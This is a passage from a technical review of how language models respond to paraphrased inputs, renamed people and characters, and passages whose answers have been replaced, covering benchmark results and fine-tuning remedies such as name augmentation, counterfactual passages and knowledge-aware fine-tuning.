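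As a control, Askari and colleagues paraphrased the same number of other sentences, chosen at random, in 2,000 CNN/DailyMail articles. Llama 2's ROUGE-2 fell by 3.6%, compared with 19.8% when they paraphrased the sentences the method selects. So paraphrasing alone does not change the summary much, and the choice of sentences matters. However, the method selects the sentences that overlap most with the reference, so rewording them almost inevitably removes that overlap.

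The paraphrases also contain errors. Llama 2 changed a dog that was "dirt-covered and emaciated" into one that was "badly injured and severely underweight". In a Reddit post, it changed "this was five years ago (im 18 now)" to say that the event happened when the writer was 18. The only check was an automatic similarity score, which was above 0.9 on every dataset and evidently misses such errors. Llama 2 wrote the paraphrases, and their style may have suited it better than BART, so the table is a poor basis for ranking the two models.

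### Missing words and changed characters

Neerudu, Oota and colleagues (2023), in *On Robustness of Finetuned Transformer-based NLP Models*, fine-tuned T5-base and the decoder-only model GPT-2 on three generation tasks, including XSum summaries. They perturbed the inputs by deleting nouns, verbs, or the first or last word, swapping words, adding irrelevant words, changing characters, and switching the gender of words. These changes are cruder than paraphrases. Their robustness score is one minus the relative drop in performance, so a score of 1 means no loss.

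For T5's summaries, measured by ROUGE-2, swapping words gave a score of 0.97 and adding words 0.90. Deleting the nouns gave 0.39, as did changing characters with a probability of 10%. T5 evidently depends much more on which content words are in the input than on their order, which agrees with the results on SQL. But deleting an article's nouns also removes much of its information, so the summary should get worse, and this isn't a failure of robustness. Changing characters is a fairer test, since a person can usually still read the text.

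GPT-2 had higher robustness scores than T5 on both of these perturbations, 0.78 for deleted nouns and 0.61 for changed characters, and Neerudu and colleagues conclude that it is the more robust model. But its ROUGE-2 before the perturbations was much lower, 0.078 against 0.126, and this is mostly why it kept a larger share of its score. After the character changes, both models had a ROUGE-2 of about 0.05.

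### T5 beside large decoder-only models

Otmakhova, Truong and colleagues (2025), in *FLUKE*, tested T5-base alongside recent large models. They used GPT-4o to make 17 kinds of small change to test items, each limited to one linguistic feature, and had people check the modified items. Some changes, such as negation, alter the meaning and therefore the correct answer. Others only reword the item, for instance by making an active sentence passive or using casual English. The score is the share of items on which a model goes from right to wrong or from wrong to right. They gave T5 an extra layer that picks a label instead of having it write text, so the results bear on how well it understands reworded input but not on its generation.

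One task was to decide which person a pronoun refers to. Putting the sentence into the passive changed whether T5 answered correctly on 41% of the items, compared with 26% for GPT-4o, 16% for Claude 3.5 and 10% for GPT-5. The models differed less when the sentence was rewritten in a casual style, which changed the result on 18% of items for T5 and 12% to 19% for the large models. Replacing single words with synonyms or related terms changed it on 5% of items for T5 and 9% to 18% for the large models. Each figure is based on about 100 items, so differences of a few points could easily be chance, but the gap between T5 and GPT-5 on the passive is much larger than chance would explain.

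The large models did not do better on every task. When finding names in a text, T5 averaged 8.3% over all 17 changes, compared with 9.3% for GPT-5 and 13.0% for DeepSeek R1. Part of this difference may be random variation, because Otmakhova and colleagues ran GPT-5 and DeepSeek R1 at temperature 1, where the same input can produce different answers. They ran the other large models at temperature 0, which makes the output nearly deterministic. Some of GPT-5's and DeepSeek R1's answers would probably have changed even without any rewording.

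Rewording mattered much less on school mathematics problems, which only the large models attempted. Putting the problems in the passive voice changed GPT-5's result on 1% of them, and putting them in a casual style changed it on 4%. On tests of following instructions, the passive changed 6% to 15% of the results. Wording has fewer ways to affect the result when the answer is a single number.

Codex, an older decoder-only model from OpenAI for program code, shows a similar mix of strengths and weaknesses on SQL. Chang and colleagues tested it on Dr.Spider's questions without fine-tuning. Over the nine kinds of rewording, its score fell from 75.3% to 60.8%, a larger drop than that of PICARD, which started from nearly the same score. Codex handled value synonyms better, falling from 72.1% to 59.9%, but it lost 30 points where the phrasing implies the column. Chang and colleagues suggest that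 Codex learned from comments in code, which rarely use such conversational phrasing, but they call this explanation subjective because OpenAI had not published the details of Codex's training.

Navarro Carranza (2025), in *LLMs Show Surface-Form Brittleness Under Paraphrase Stress Tests*, ran a simpler experiment on two seven-billion-parameter decoder-only models, Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B. Each model answered about 600 school-level multiple-choice science questions from the ARC benchmark, first as originally written and then as paraphrased by the other model, with the answer options unchanged. Qwen's accuracy fell from 90% to 84% on the easier questions and from 89% to 83% on the harder ones. Mistral's fell from 84% to 74% and from 75% to 69%.

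These losses are larger than PICARD's loss on Dr.Spider's control paraphrases, even though the models only had to pick a letter. One possible reason is that the original questions, or near copies, were in the models' pre-training data. If so, the original wording would be unusually easy for them, and their scores on the paraphrases would reflect their ordinary ability. Navarro Carranza raises this possibility but did not check the training data.

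The paraphrases are a second source of doubt, because Navarro Carranza found on inspection that some added or left out information, and no person filtered them. But the program kept the original question whenever the paraphrasing model failed three times to produce an acceptable version, which makes the measured drop smaller. The two models are also small and date from 2024, so their drop of 6 to 10 points is not an estimate for the much stronger models of late 2026.

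## Tests that rename people and organizations throughout a text

A renaming test changes only the names in a text, so unfamiliar phrasing can't explain a model's errors. Jia and colleagues ran the most detailed test of this kind on a sequence-to-sequence model and found that average scores fell only slightly. BART-large's summaries of SAMSum dialogues scored 28.12 out of 100 on ROUGE-2 with the speakers' original names. With randomly chosen names, they scored 27.66 or 27.19, depending on where the names came from, a relative drop of 1.6% or 3.3%.

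The individual summaries changed far more than the average. In a pilot, switching the names changed about 74% of the summaries, and about 70% of those differed in content rather than just wording, so roughly half of the dialogues got a summary with different content. The decoding procedure makes no random choices, so the name changes caused these differences. Some summaries got better and others worse, and these changes nearly cancel out in the average.

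### Measuring speaker-name sensitivity

Jia and colleagues define speaker-name sensitivity as the differences among a model's outputs when the input dialogues are identical except for the speakers' names. To measure it, they give each test dialogue five random sets of new names, run the model on all five versions, and put the original names back into the outputs. Let $\hat{o}_i^t$ be the restored output for dialogue $i$ under renaming $t$, let $o_i$ be the human reference, and let Score be a measure of overlap such as ROUGE-2. They then compute three numbers for each dialogue and average them over the test set:

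$$\text{pairwise sensitivity} = \operatorname*{mean}_{t_1 \neq t_2}\left[1 - \text{Score}(\hat{o}_i^{t_1}, \hat{o}_i^{t_2})\right]$$

$$\text{score range} = \max_t \text{Score}(o_i, \hat{o}_i^t) - \min_t \text{Score}(o_i, \hat{o}_i^t)$$

$$\text{score deviation} = \operatorname*{StdDev}_t \text{Score}(o_i, \hat{o}_i^t)$$

All three scores are zero for a model that ignores names. If a model writes five different but equally good summaries, only the pairwise score is high.

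With names from the SAMSum training set, plain BART had a pairwise sensitivity of 31.24, a range of 13.98 and a deviation of 5.51, all based on ROUGE-2. The range is the gap between the highest and lowest scores that the five sets of names produced for the same dialogue. It equals half the model's average score, while the average scores of all the methods in the study differ by at most about two points.

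The sensitivity was also high on Molweni, a set of chats about the Ubuntu operating system, where the model had to write a question for a given answer or answer a given question. For the answers, the pairwise sensitivity was 54.98 with BLEU but only 7.54 with ROUGE-L, which is based on the longest shared sequence of words. The BLEU figure is probably an artefact of the answers' length, which averages four words. BLEU usually counts matching sequences of up to four words, so even two identical answers can score badly if they are shorter than that.

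Renaming a single speaker in a SAMSum dialogue produces most of the effect, with a pairwise sensitivity of 25.53. The effect is largest for speakers who open the dialogue or talk a lot. The models generally did best when the new name was a common first name and worst when it was also an ordinary word, such as June or Florida. Such names did even worse than names that never occur in BART's pre-training text, presumably because the everyday meaning dominates the model's representation of the word.

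Jia and colleagues also compared names typical of four racial groups in the United States, and every model summarized dialogues worse when the speakers had Asian names. Several names on the lists have other meanings (Can and Gang on the Asian list, Mark and Georgia on the White one), so the results may partly reflect those meanings.

### Remedies during fine-tuning

The simplest remedy is name augmentation. Jia and colleagues made a copy of each training example with different speaker names and fine-tuned BART on both versions. The standard training loss still doesn't compare the model's outputs for the two versions.

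They therefore added two penalties, which they call insensitivity losses. Their pilot had linked differing outputs to differences in cross-attention but not in the encoder's self-attention, so the first penalty applies to cross-attention. The decoder computes cross-attention several times in parallel, in units called heads. For each head, the method

1. averages the weights over all output tokens, which leaves one weight per input token;
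2. adds up the weights of the fragments of a split name, so that "Rob" and "inson" together correspond to "John";
3. pads the shorter list with zeros if the two versions were cut off at different points.

The second penalty applies to the vectors in the decoder's last layer. During training, the decoder receives the correct output so far rather than its own, so both versions have the same words in the same order, except for the names. The method drops the vectors that predict name tokens, trims any extra vectors at the end, and compares the rest.

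Let $\widetilde{CA}_k$ be the adjusted attention weights for version $k$ and $\widetilde{DH}_k$ the adjusted decoder vectors. With $K$ versions of each dialogue, the penalties are

$$\mathcal{L}_{ca} = \frac{1}{K(K-1)} \sum_{k \neq l} \text{MSE}(\widetilde{CA}_k, \widetilde{CA}_l), \qquad \mathcal{L}_{dh} = \frac{1}{K(K-1)} \sum_{k \neq l} \text{MSE}(\widetilde{DH}_k, \widetilde{DH}_l),$$

where MSE is the mean squared difference. Training then minimizes

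$$\mathcal{L}_{total} = \mathcal{L}_{gen} + \alpha \mathcal{L}_{ca} + \beta \mathcal{L}_{dh},$$

where $\mathcal{L}_{gen}$ is the ordinary training penalty. For summaries they set $\alpha$ to 1 and $\beta$ to 10. Limited memory kept them to two versions per dialogue, so each penalty is a single comparison. The finished model runs exactly as before, with no extra cost at test time.

The table gives results on SAMSum. The large pool contains more than 117,000 names, many of them rare. The marker vectors are another remedy from earlier work. The model adds one of two learned vectors to each token to signal whether the token should influence the output.

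| Fine-tuning method | ROUGE-2, training-set names | Pairwise sensitivity | ROUGE-2, large pool | Pairwise sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 27.66 | 31.24 | 27.19 | 33.10 |
| Marker vectors | 27.63 | 29.39 | 27.22 | 31.38 |
| Name augmentation | 27.82 | 27.35 | 27.50 | 28.17 |
| Augmentation with both losses | 28.79 | 21.36 | 28.44 | 25.37 |

Augmentation alone removes about an eighth of the sensitivity to training-set names, and adding the losses removes about a third, the best result in the table. The losses also raise ROUGE-2 by around one point, so the added stability doesn't come from vaguer summaries. Their advantage over plain augmentation shrinks from 6.0 points on training-set names to 2.8 on the large pool, which suggests that some of the benefit is tied to names seen in fine-tuning.

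To separate the effects of the two losses, they also trained models with only one of them. In question generation, the score deviation (measured with BLEU) was 3.52 with augmentation alone, 3.01 with the cross-attention loss added, 2.47 with the decoder loss added instead, and 2.35 with both. The decoder loss helped more on most measures, perhaps because the decoder's last layer directly determines the next word. Because overlap scores miss some differences between summaries, three people also judged 200 pairs of summaries per method. Differences in content were the most common kind, and the model with both losses produced fewer of them and more identical pairs.

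These results cover English text and a single architecture. Jia and colleagues also show one example in which ChatGPT left the third speaker out of its summary of a dialogue with changed names, but they did not measure how often this happens.

### Replacing names before the model reads them

A system can also replace the names in its input, run the model, and restore the original names in the output. The most drastic version replaces speakers' names with "Speaker1", "Speaker2" and so on, in order of appearance. All renamed copies of a dialogue then become identical inputs, so sensitivity to the speakers' names is zero. A milder version draws replacements from 100 common male and 100 common female names. For both versions, Jia and colleagues also fine-tuned the model on text with the replacement names.

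| Names in the model's input | ROUGE-2 | Pairwise sensitivity |
|---|---|---|
| Speaker IDs | 26.97 | 0 |
| Common names | 28.55 | 25.17 |
| Common names with augmentation | 27.86 | 25.03 |
| Common names with augmentation and both losses | 28.73 | 17.25 |

Summary scores vary less when the model is given common names, and fine-tuning on those names reduces the variation a little more. The deviation in BERTScore was 2.49 for the plain model with training-set names, 2.24 for the same model with common names, and 2.09 after fine-tuning on common names. The remaining sensitivity arises because the system picks the common names at random. If it assigned them by gender and speaking order, so that the first woman to speak always got the same name, changing a speaker's name to another of the same gender would not affect the summary.

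Khalifa, Ballesteros and McKeown introduced the common-name method two years earlier in *A Bag of Tricks for Dialogue Summarization* (2021), to improve quality rather than stability. They suspected that BART had trouble with names it had rarely seen in pre-training. They used a program to guess each speaker's gender from the name, then replaced the name with a random common name of that gender. ROUGE-2 on the SAMSum test set rose from 25.20 to 25.91. The gain was larger for dialogues with seven or more speakers, but SAMSum averages about 2.4 speakers per dialogue, so few dialogues support that finding.

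They also gave BART further pre-training on dialogue before fine-tuning it. With 140,000 utterances from PersonaChat, a collection of casual conversations, ROUGE-2 rose to 25.64. Adding 12 million Reddit comments did not consistently improve results, perhaps because the comments resemble SAMSum's chats less closely. When they combined the PersonaChat pre-training with training on a story-ending task, ROUGE-2 was 25.54. Adding the name swap raised it only to 25.70 and lowered ROUGE-1 and ROUGE-L. The further pre-training may have already fixed what the swap fixes. But the test set has only about 800 dialogues, which Khalifa and colleagues say makes statistical significance hard to establish.

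Replacing names at test time hurts performance when the names carry information. Replacing them with speaker IDs lowered ROUGE-2 on SAMSum by more than a point but did not hurt performance on Molweni, where speakers use nicknames such as "zykotick9". This is probably because SAMSum summaries describe people in the third person, and the first name is often the only clue to whether "he" or "she" is right. Swapping in a name of the same gender keeps that clue if the program guesses the gender correctly. One SAMSum reference summary refers to a speaker called Orion as "her", and a program could easily guess that gender wrong from the name alone.

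### False inferences from a name

Names can also lead a model to add facts that contradict the text. In *When Do Pre-Training Biases Propagate to Downstream Tasks?*, Ladhak, Durmus and colleagues (2023) replaced the subject's name in the opening paragraphs of Wikipedia biographies with one typical of another country. They changed nothing else, including the stated nationality. In one case, the French sprinter Antoine Richard became Naoki Tsukahara, "a former athlete from France". A BART model fine-tuned on XSum wrote that Tsukahara was born in Tokyo to a Japanese father and a French mother.

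BART made up a nationality from the new name in 12.9% of its summaries. The rate was 27.1% for Asian names, 13.1% for European, 3.7% for African and 2.8% for names from the Americas. BART's memory of the real people can't fully explain this, because the pattern was similar for names from outside Wikipedia, at 26% for Chinese names, 32% for Vietnamese and 2% for French.

The associations seem to come from pre-training. Ladhak and colleagues had the pre-trained model fill in the country in sentences of the form "[Name] is a citizen of". The countries it predicted most accurately were largely those that wrongly appeared in summaries, with a rank correlation of about 0.8. PEGASUS made the error less often, in 4.6% of cases for Asian names, but it also copied far longer stretches of the article, which gave it fewer chances to add unsupported details.

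Fine-tuning only a small set of added parameters, known as adapters, halved BART's overall rate to 6.7% and lowered ROUGE-L by about one point. Training only the last decoder layer reduced the rate to 4.6%, but the model copied more text into its summaries and ROUGE-L fell by almost four points. The same nationalities remained the most affected with both methods.

Gupta, Varimalla and colleagues (2025), in *AdvSumm*, applied the same test to a training method that alters the encoder states instead of the text. For each training article, the method calculates which small change to the encoder states would increase the model's error most, makes that change, and trains the model to write the correct summary anyway. With encoder states $e_x$ and training loss $\mathcal{L}$, the altered states are

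$$e'_x = e_x + \epsilon \cdot \text{sign}\left(\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial e_x}\right),$$

where $\epsilon$ sets the size of the change. The rate of invented nationalities fell from 5.6% to 1.8%. Adding paraphrased training articles, made by translating them into German and back, lowered it only to 4.0%. ROUGE-1 fell from 43.5 to 40.0 with the altered states and to 41.9 with the paraphrases.

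The choice of model mattered more than the method. Flan-T5 base, a T5 model further trained on many tasks, had an error rate of 0.8% after ordinary fine-tuning, at the same ROUGE-1 of 40.0. The altered states barely lowered that error rate. BART's starting error rate is less than half that in the earlier study, although both studies used BART fine-tuned on XSum, so the size of the problem depends on details of the training run or the test sample.

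According to *Bias in News Summarization* (2023), when a person in a news article is renamed, BART and PEGASUS sometimes use the original name in the summary. The rest of the article still identifies the person, and the model fills in the name it learned in training.

### Average names and worst-case names in encoder-only models

Scores drop more in tests on encoder-only models, but mostly because these tests are designed to find the least favourable names. *What's in a Name?* (2020) tried 50 random replacements for the name in each test item and recorded BERT's best and worst results. It also measured stability, the share of items where the output stayed the same whichever name was used.

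| Task and replaced names | Original | Random names | Worst of 50 | Best of 50 | Stability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judging whether two sentences are paraphrases, companies | 84.8 | 85.5 | 79.9 | 90.0 | 87% |
| Correcting grammar, people | 50.9 | 50.0 | 36.5 | 58.3 | 75% |
| Finding which expressions refer to the same person, people | 76.5 | 76.4 | 60.9 | 87.9 | 13% |

As with BART on dialogues, random names hardly change the average score, but scores vary widely between the best and worst names. An encoder-decoder for grammar correction showed the same pattern, scoring 42.3 with the original names, 36.7 with the worst and 45.2 with the best. The worst score shows how badly a model can do for an individual user, but it overstates the loss for users in general.

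The same source proposes a remedy that needs no retraining. The system runs the model on the original input and on copies with familiar names, such as John for a person, and combines the probabilities of each possible output. If $\pi$ is the probability that the software found the name correctly, and $x_1, \dots, x_M$ are the copies of input $x$, the new probability of output $y$ is proportional to

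$$(1-\pi)\,P(y \mid x) + \pi \left(P(y \mid x)\prod_{m=1}^{M} P(y \mid x_m)\right)^{\frac{1}{M+1}}.$$

With a single copy, the worst-case score for grammar correction rose from 36.5 to 47.1, and the score on the original names rose slightly, to 51.8. The best-case score fell from 58.3 to 55.4, as expected from averaging. Two runs per input are therefore enough. Unlike a plain swap, this method keeps some of the information in the original name. *What's in a Name?* reports results only for BERT models, not for the encoder-decoder.

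Renaming people in SQuAD barely changed BERT's score, which went from 82.0 to 81.9. But *On the Robustness of Reading Comprehension Models to Entity Renaming* (2021) found that renaming lowered accuracy on all five of its datasets, though further pre-training with whole entity names masked could reduce the drop. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Machine Reading Comprehension Models*, Siro and Ajayi (2023) put African names into a SQuAD-based test and found that names of people caused more trouble than names of places or organizations.

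The largest drops are in relation extraction, where a model must identify how two entities in a sentence are related, for example as parent and child. In *How Fragile is Relation Extraction under Entity Replacements?*, Wang, Hooi and colleagues (2023) replaced the names of people and organizations with random names of the same type from Wikipedia. They report that F1, which combines precision and recall, fell by 30% to 50%. Of the two main models, LUKE fell from 72.7 to 45.0 and IRE from 74.6 to 49.3.

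Their procedure replaces the names, then replaces them again in the items the model still gets right, up to 200 times. If random names made a model fail on an item 1% of the time, the model would have an 87% chance of failing on that item at least once in 200 rounds. The drop therefore reflects a repeated search for names that cause errors, and average performance under renaming is probably much better.

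The models clearly do use the names, however. The original test set uses 420 names as the subjects of 15,509 sentences, and in more than 70% of the sentences a model can give the right answer from the names alone. When Wang and colleagues replaced the names with placeholders that state only the type of entity, IRE scored 61 on both the original and the renamed test. This was 14 points below its normal score on the original test and 12 above its normal score on the renamed one. A method that corrects for what the model would predict from the names alone scored higher on both, with 74.7 on the original test and 64.2 on the renamed one.

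Some of the evidence that names provide is legitimate. In one altered sentence, a mother and daughter who shared the surname Kercher became Sanju Yadav and Matti Koistinen. The sentence still says that one is the other's mother, but it no longer includes the shared surname, which a human reader would also use as a clue.

### Renamed characters in tests from 2026

Recent renaming tests mostly cover large decoder-only models and characters from films and television series. Kang, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *Honeyed Words, Hidden Daggers*, used multiple-choice questions about scenes from the Chinese drama *Empresses in the Palace*, such as what a character really means by a polite remark. They gave the characters two sets of new names while keeping their ranks and relationships. They excluded 17 questions that had unresolved problems or answers that depended on a name, which left 508. The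 table shows accuracy in percent.

| Model | Original names | New names (mean of two sets) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-Max | 67.9 | 58.2 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 61.8 | 58.3 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 56.5 | 52.7 |
| Qwen3-8B | 36.2 | 32.5 |
| Qwen3-8B, trained on expert readings of the drama | 63.4 | 64.1 |

The strongest model's score fell the most, and the small trained model scored higher than it on the renamed scenes. The drama is famous, so a large model probably saw the plot in pre-training and can recall it from the names. Each scene stops before its consequences unfold, so knowing the plot would help answer the questions. The drop may therefore reflect lost access to background knowledge as much as poor reading. The results are averages, so they also don't show how many of the trained model's individual answers changed.

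The effects were milder and less regular in *STAGE* (2026), which replaced the names of screenplay characters with pseudonyms. For Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, accuracy fell most on questions about characters and their motives. On questions about how the story progresses, GPT-5.5 did slightly better with pseudonyms than with the original names.

A loss after renaming does not prove that a model had memorized the original. *ALIAS* (2026) tested this on specifications in TLA+, a formal language for describing how software systems behave. Renaming lowered the correctness of Claude Opus 4.8 by about a third, but the loss was concentrated in tasks that did not tell the model which names the grading program expected. Renaming had made those names random, so no model could have guessed them. On the 33 tasks that stated every name, the loss was 7.3 points, which was within the margin of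 error. Renaming also lowered a Qwen model's score by 4.9 points on tasks it had never seen, a loss that memorization could not explain.

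## Tests that replace the answer in the text

A model may do worse after a renaming because it can no longer use knowledge it had linked to the old name, or because it handles the new name badly. Replacing the answer in the text helps to tell these causes apart, because the text and the model's memory then support different answers. If "Taiwan" replaces "Germany" in a passage about the First World War and the model still answers "Germany", the answer came from pre-training or fine-tuning, unless other details in the passage still point to Germany.

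### Four kinds of replacement

Longpre and colleagues used Natural Questions, which contains questions that people typed into Google, and NewsQA, which contains questions about news articles. They kept questions whose answer was a person, date, number, organization or place, and used a program to replace every mention of that answer in the passage. They chose the replacement in four ways.

| Substitution | Source of the new answer | Replacement for "Saint Peter" |
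|---|---|---|
| Alias | Another name for the same thing | Simon Peter |
| Corpus | An answer of the same type from the same dataset | Mary Quant |
| Type swap | An answer of a different type from the same dataset | the United Nations |
| Popularity | An entity of the same type with a chosen number of monthly Wikipedia page views | John Wayne |

They fine-tuned T5 to answer a question from a single passage. During fine-tuning, this passage was the top result from a search program called DPR, so it did not always contain the answer. In the test, they skipped the search and gave the model either the correct passage or its altered copy.

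They counted only the questions that the model had answered correctly from the original passage. Let $p_o$ be the share of these for which it still gives the original answer after the replacement, and $p_s$ the share for which it gives the substitute. The memorization ratio is

$$M_R = \frac{p_o}{p_o + p_s}.$$

In one test on Natural Questions, the model gave the original answer 17% of the time and the substitute 47% of the time, so the ratio was $17/(17+47)$, or 27%. The ratio excludes the other 36% of its answers, which were neither.

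### When T5 repeats the old answer

The ratio was much higher when the answer had appeared in the fine-tuning data. With corpus substitution, T5 fine-tuned on Natural Questions had a ratio of 29.5% on its own training questions and 27.1% on new questions whose answers also occur in the training set. The ratio was only 1.5% on new questions with unseen answers, and 9.3% on NewsQA. A model fine-tuned on NewsQA instead repeated the original answer much more often, up to 75% of the time.

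Even where the ratio was low, the model often failed to use the passage. When fine-tuned on Natural Questions, it rarely gave the substitute answer more than half of the time. Of 40 answers that were neither the original nor the substitute, 19 did not appear in the passage. For example, when the meaning of "El Pollo Loco" in the passage was changed from "The Crazy Chicken" to "Chile", the model answered "the oiled bird".

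The model was usually less confident in its answer after the replacement. On questions like those in its training data, the probability it gave its answer fell in about 74% of cases, compared with the 50% expected by chance. A system could decline to answer when its confidence is low, but Longpre and colleagues point out that this only replaces wrong answers with no answer.

Alias substitution creates no conflict with memory, yet at least 15% of T5's answers were neither the original name nor the alias. Strict marking explains about 40% of these cases, but in others the model copied an unrelated phrase from the passage or made up an answer. The model therefore made real errors on at least 8% or 9% of the questions, though this estimate is rough because it relies on a sample of 40 answers. Memory of the old answer is only one reason that changed names cause errors.

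The model is also less likely to accept a new answer that fits poorly. When a text answer replaced a number or date, the model gave the original answer at least 83% of the time. It was more likely to accept a replacement for a person, place or organization. With replacements of the same type, T5 accepted famous people more readily than obscure ones. Both effects appeared mainly on questions close to the training data. Rejecting absurd replacements may be useful, since it offers some protection against false statements planted in a document collection.

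### Poor passages during fine-tuning

To test whether the search results cause memorization, Longpre and colleagues fine-tuned more T5 models on lower-ranked passages and on passages from a simpler search based on word counts. The memorization ratio was higher when fewer of the training passages contained the answer. If a passage doesn't contain the answer, the model can lower its training loss only by memorizing the answer, so training on such passages teaches it to ignore the input.

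Fine-tuning on the correct passages reduced the ratio to a minimum, but people have to identify those passages, which is expensive, and the usual practice is to train on search results. A model that can only mark a phrase in the passage also avoids the problem. RoBERTa, used this way, had a negligible ratio but still marked a wrong phrase at least 15% of the time, and 27% of the time on NewsQA.

### Readers that receive many passages

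Most question-answering systems give the model many search results, so that one bad result matters less. Chen, Zhang and Choi (2022) argue in *Rich Knowledge Sources Bring Complex Knowledge Conflicts* that much of the memorization Longpre and colleagues found came from giving the model only one passage. They tested Fusion-in-Decoder, a reader built on T5-large. Its encoder processes each passage together with the question, and its decoder applies cross-attention to the encoder states of all the passages at once.

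They replaced the answer in every passage and otherwise followed the earlier test. The table gives results in percent for versions given the same number of passages in fine-tuning and in the test. The last column is for TriviaQA, a collection of trivia questions, and the others are for Natural Questions.

| Passages per question | Questions with the answer in the search results | Original answer | New answer | Memorization ratio | Ratio on TriviaQA |
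|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 48.5 | 10.1 | 61.1 | 14.1 | 34.8 |
| 5 | 72.9 | 2.7 | 53.1 | 4.8 | 16.9 |
| 20 | 83.1 | 1.0 | 50.0 | 2.0 | 14.5 |
| 50 | 86.8 | 1.1 | 50.4 | 2.1 | 10.6 |
| 100 | 88.7 | 2.4 | 64.5 | 3.6 | 8.5 |

How often the model gives the original answer depends on the number of passages used in fine-tuning, not in the test. A version fine-tuned with 50 passages per question but tested with one gave the original answer only 0.3% of the time. This supports Longpre and colleagues' explanation, because with 50 passages the training input nearly always contains the answer. Chen and colleagues expect more memorization when the search is much worse or the model has learned many more facts.

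Memory still affects the output when the passages disagree. On Natural Questions, an average of 16.7 of the 100 passages contain the answer. When Chen and colleagues changed the answer in a random half of these, the reader gave the original answer 52% of the time and the new one 25%. They conclude that the reader uses memory to settle the conflict. But a random new answer also fits its passage less well, so the reader might favour the original without remembering it. They therefore also tried a realistic replacement, the correct answer to another reading of the same question. On questions whose answers were not seen in fine-tuning, the memorization ratio was 62% with random replacements and 55% with realistic ones, close to the 50% expected from a reader with no preference. These figures come from different subsets of the questions, so the comparison is rough.

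A model can follow the passage without understanding it. Chen and colleagues changed sentences such as "the 1995 Bills won the AFC East" to "the 1995 Bills did not win the AFC East", which removes the answer to the question of when the team last won. Even when they negated every sentence that contained the answer, the model still gave that answer 71% of the time with 100 passages and 75% with one. It mostly copies a name or date of the right type, so it can pass an answer-replacement test while ignoring the rest of the sentence.

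Chen and colleagues attribute most of the memorization to fine-tuning. When they replaced the answer in all the passages, the ratio was 4.1% for questions whose answers occur in the training set and 0.5% for the others. On TriviaQA, the ratios were 9.4% and 2.8%. This agrees with the gap between seen and unseen answers in the earlier test. However, answers that recur in a question set are probably also common in pre-training text, so the comparison does not fully separate the effects of fine-tuning and pre-training.

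### Problems with the memorization ratio

The ratio can rank models wrongly because it leaves out all other answers. In the table, the version with 20 passages has a lower ratio on Natural Questions than the version with 100, but it also gives the new answer less often (50.0% against 64.5%). Each version is scored only on the questions it had answered correctly before, which could explain a small part of this difference. The share of new answers is at least as important as the ratio and should appear beside it.

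Du, Snæbjarnarson and colleagues (2024), in *Context versus Prior Knowledge in Language Models*, raise other objections to the ratio. It describes a model with a single number, although the model may keep its remembered answer for one person and not another, or change its answer for one passage and not another. It also applies only when the passage contradicts the model's memory, so it does not measure how the model responds to passages that confirm what it has learned or add something new.

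They propose two scores that compare the model's probabilities with and without a passage. For a question $q$ and a passage $c$, the persuasion score is

$$\psi(c, q) = \sum_a p(a \mid c, q) \log \frac{p(a \mid c, q)}{p(a \mid q)},$$

where the sum runs over all possible answers $a$. The susceptibility score of the question is the average of $\psi$ over many passages. Suppose a passage makes a model certain of one answer. If the model had given that answer a probability of 50% without the passage, the persuasion score is $\log 2$, or about 0.7. If the probability had been 1%, the score is $\log 100$, or about 4.6. The final answer is the same in both cases, but the passage changed much more in the second.

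Du and colleagues tested these scores on Pythia, a family of decoder-only models whose training text is public. They asked about real entities and invented ones, such as a person called Udo König. With the 6.9-billion-parameter model, real entities were significantly less susceptible than invented ones on 73 of 122 types of open question. Susceptibility also fell as an entity and its answer appeared together more often in the training text, though the correlation was weak ($-0.23$).

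The scores measure how much a passage changes the output, so a passage that confuses the model can score as high as one that corrects it. In practice, Du and colleagues calculate the scores from only the first token of the answer, which is imprecise when two answers begin the same way. The shares of old and new answers are easier to interpret when the question is only whether a system answers from its documents.

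### Training on altered passages

If training on poor passages makes a model ignore its input, training on altered passages should make the model use it. Longpre and colleagues added a corpus-substituted copy of every training passage that contained the answer, which enlarged the training set by 25%. The table shows the memorization ratio on altered passages and the share of exactly correct answers on the original ones, before and after this change.

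| Questions | Memorization ratio | Exact match, original passages |
|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions, training set | 29.5 → 2.6 | 70.9 → 64.9 |
| Natural Questions, new, answer seen in training | 27.1 → 1.9 | 62.7 → 64.2 |
| Natural Questions, new, answer not seen | 1.5 → 0.0 | 32.9 → 40.0 |
| NewsQA | 9.3 → 0.6 | 21.4 → 25.8 |

When the added passages are used in training, memorization nearly disappears, and accuracy on unfamiliar questions rises by 4 to 7 points. Longpre and colleagues call these gains F1 in their introduction, but the figures are for exact match. Accuracy falls only on the training questions, where the earlier model could score by repeating memorized answers. The gain on unseen answers is the more useful result because it shows that the added passages improve reading even when nothing in the text is false.

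Neeman, Aharoni and colleagues (2022), in *DisentQA*, tested the same remedy with a T5 model of 11 billion parameters. They used only correct passages, yet ordinary fine-tuning gave 66.8% accuracy on altered passages, against 79.3% on the originals. Adding altered passages to the training data raised accuracy on altered passages to 79.6%. Also adding empty and unrelated passages, with "unanswerable" as the target output, raised it to 85.0%, while accuracy on the originals fell to 78.3%.

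The two additions work best together. The model recognized that an unrelated passage didn't answer the question only 28% of the time when it was trained without altered passages, but 99% of the time when it was trained with them. Neeman and colleagues also trained a version that writes two answers, one from the passage and one from memory, so that a user can see when they conflict.

Oddly, the final model scores higher on altered passages than on the originals. This may be because a random name stands out, as in "Brazil borders with seven countries" followed by a list of Ukraine's neighbours. The model may learn partly to pick the name that doesn't fit, which would be little help with a real passage reporting a real change.

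### Knowledge-aware fine-tuning

A system that always follows its input will also follow an irrelevant search result. Li, Rawat and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models with Controllable Working Memory*, therefore train a model to use a passage that implies an answer and to fall back on its memory otherwise. They call the method knowledge-aware fine-tuning, or KAFT. If $M$ is the pre-trained model, $M'$ the fine-tuned one, $q$ the question, $c$ the passage and $a$ the answer that the passage implies, the aim is

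$$M'(c + q) = \begin{cases} a & \text{if } c \text{ implies an answer to } q,\\ M(q) & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

The training data contain four kinds of passage, each with its own target output. The model also has to label the passage, so a user can see where the answer came from.

| Passage | Target answer | Label |
|---|---|---|
| Relevant | The correct answer | from context |
| Counterfactual (answer replaced) | The replacement | from context |
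| Irrelevant | The pre-trained model's own answer | irrelevant context |
| Empty | The pre-trained model's own answer | empty context |

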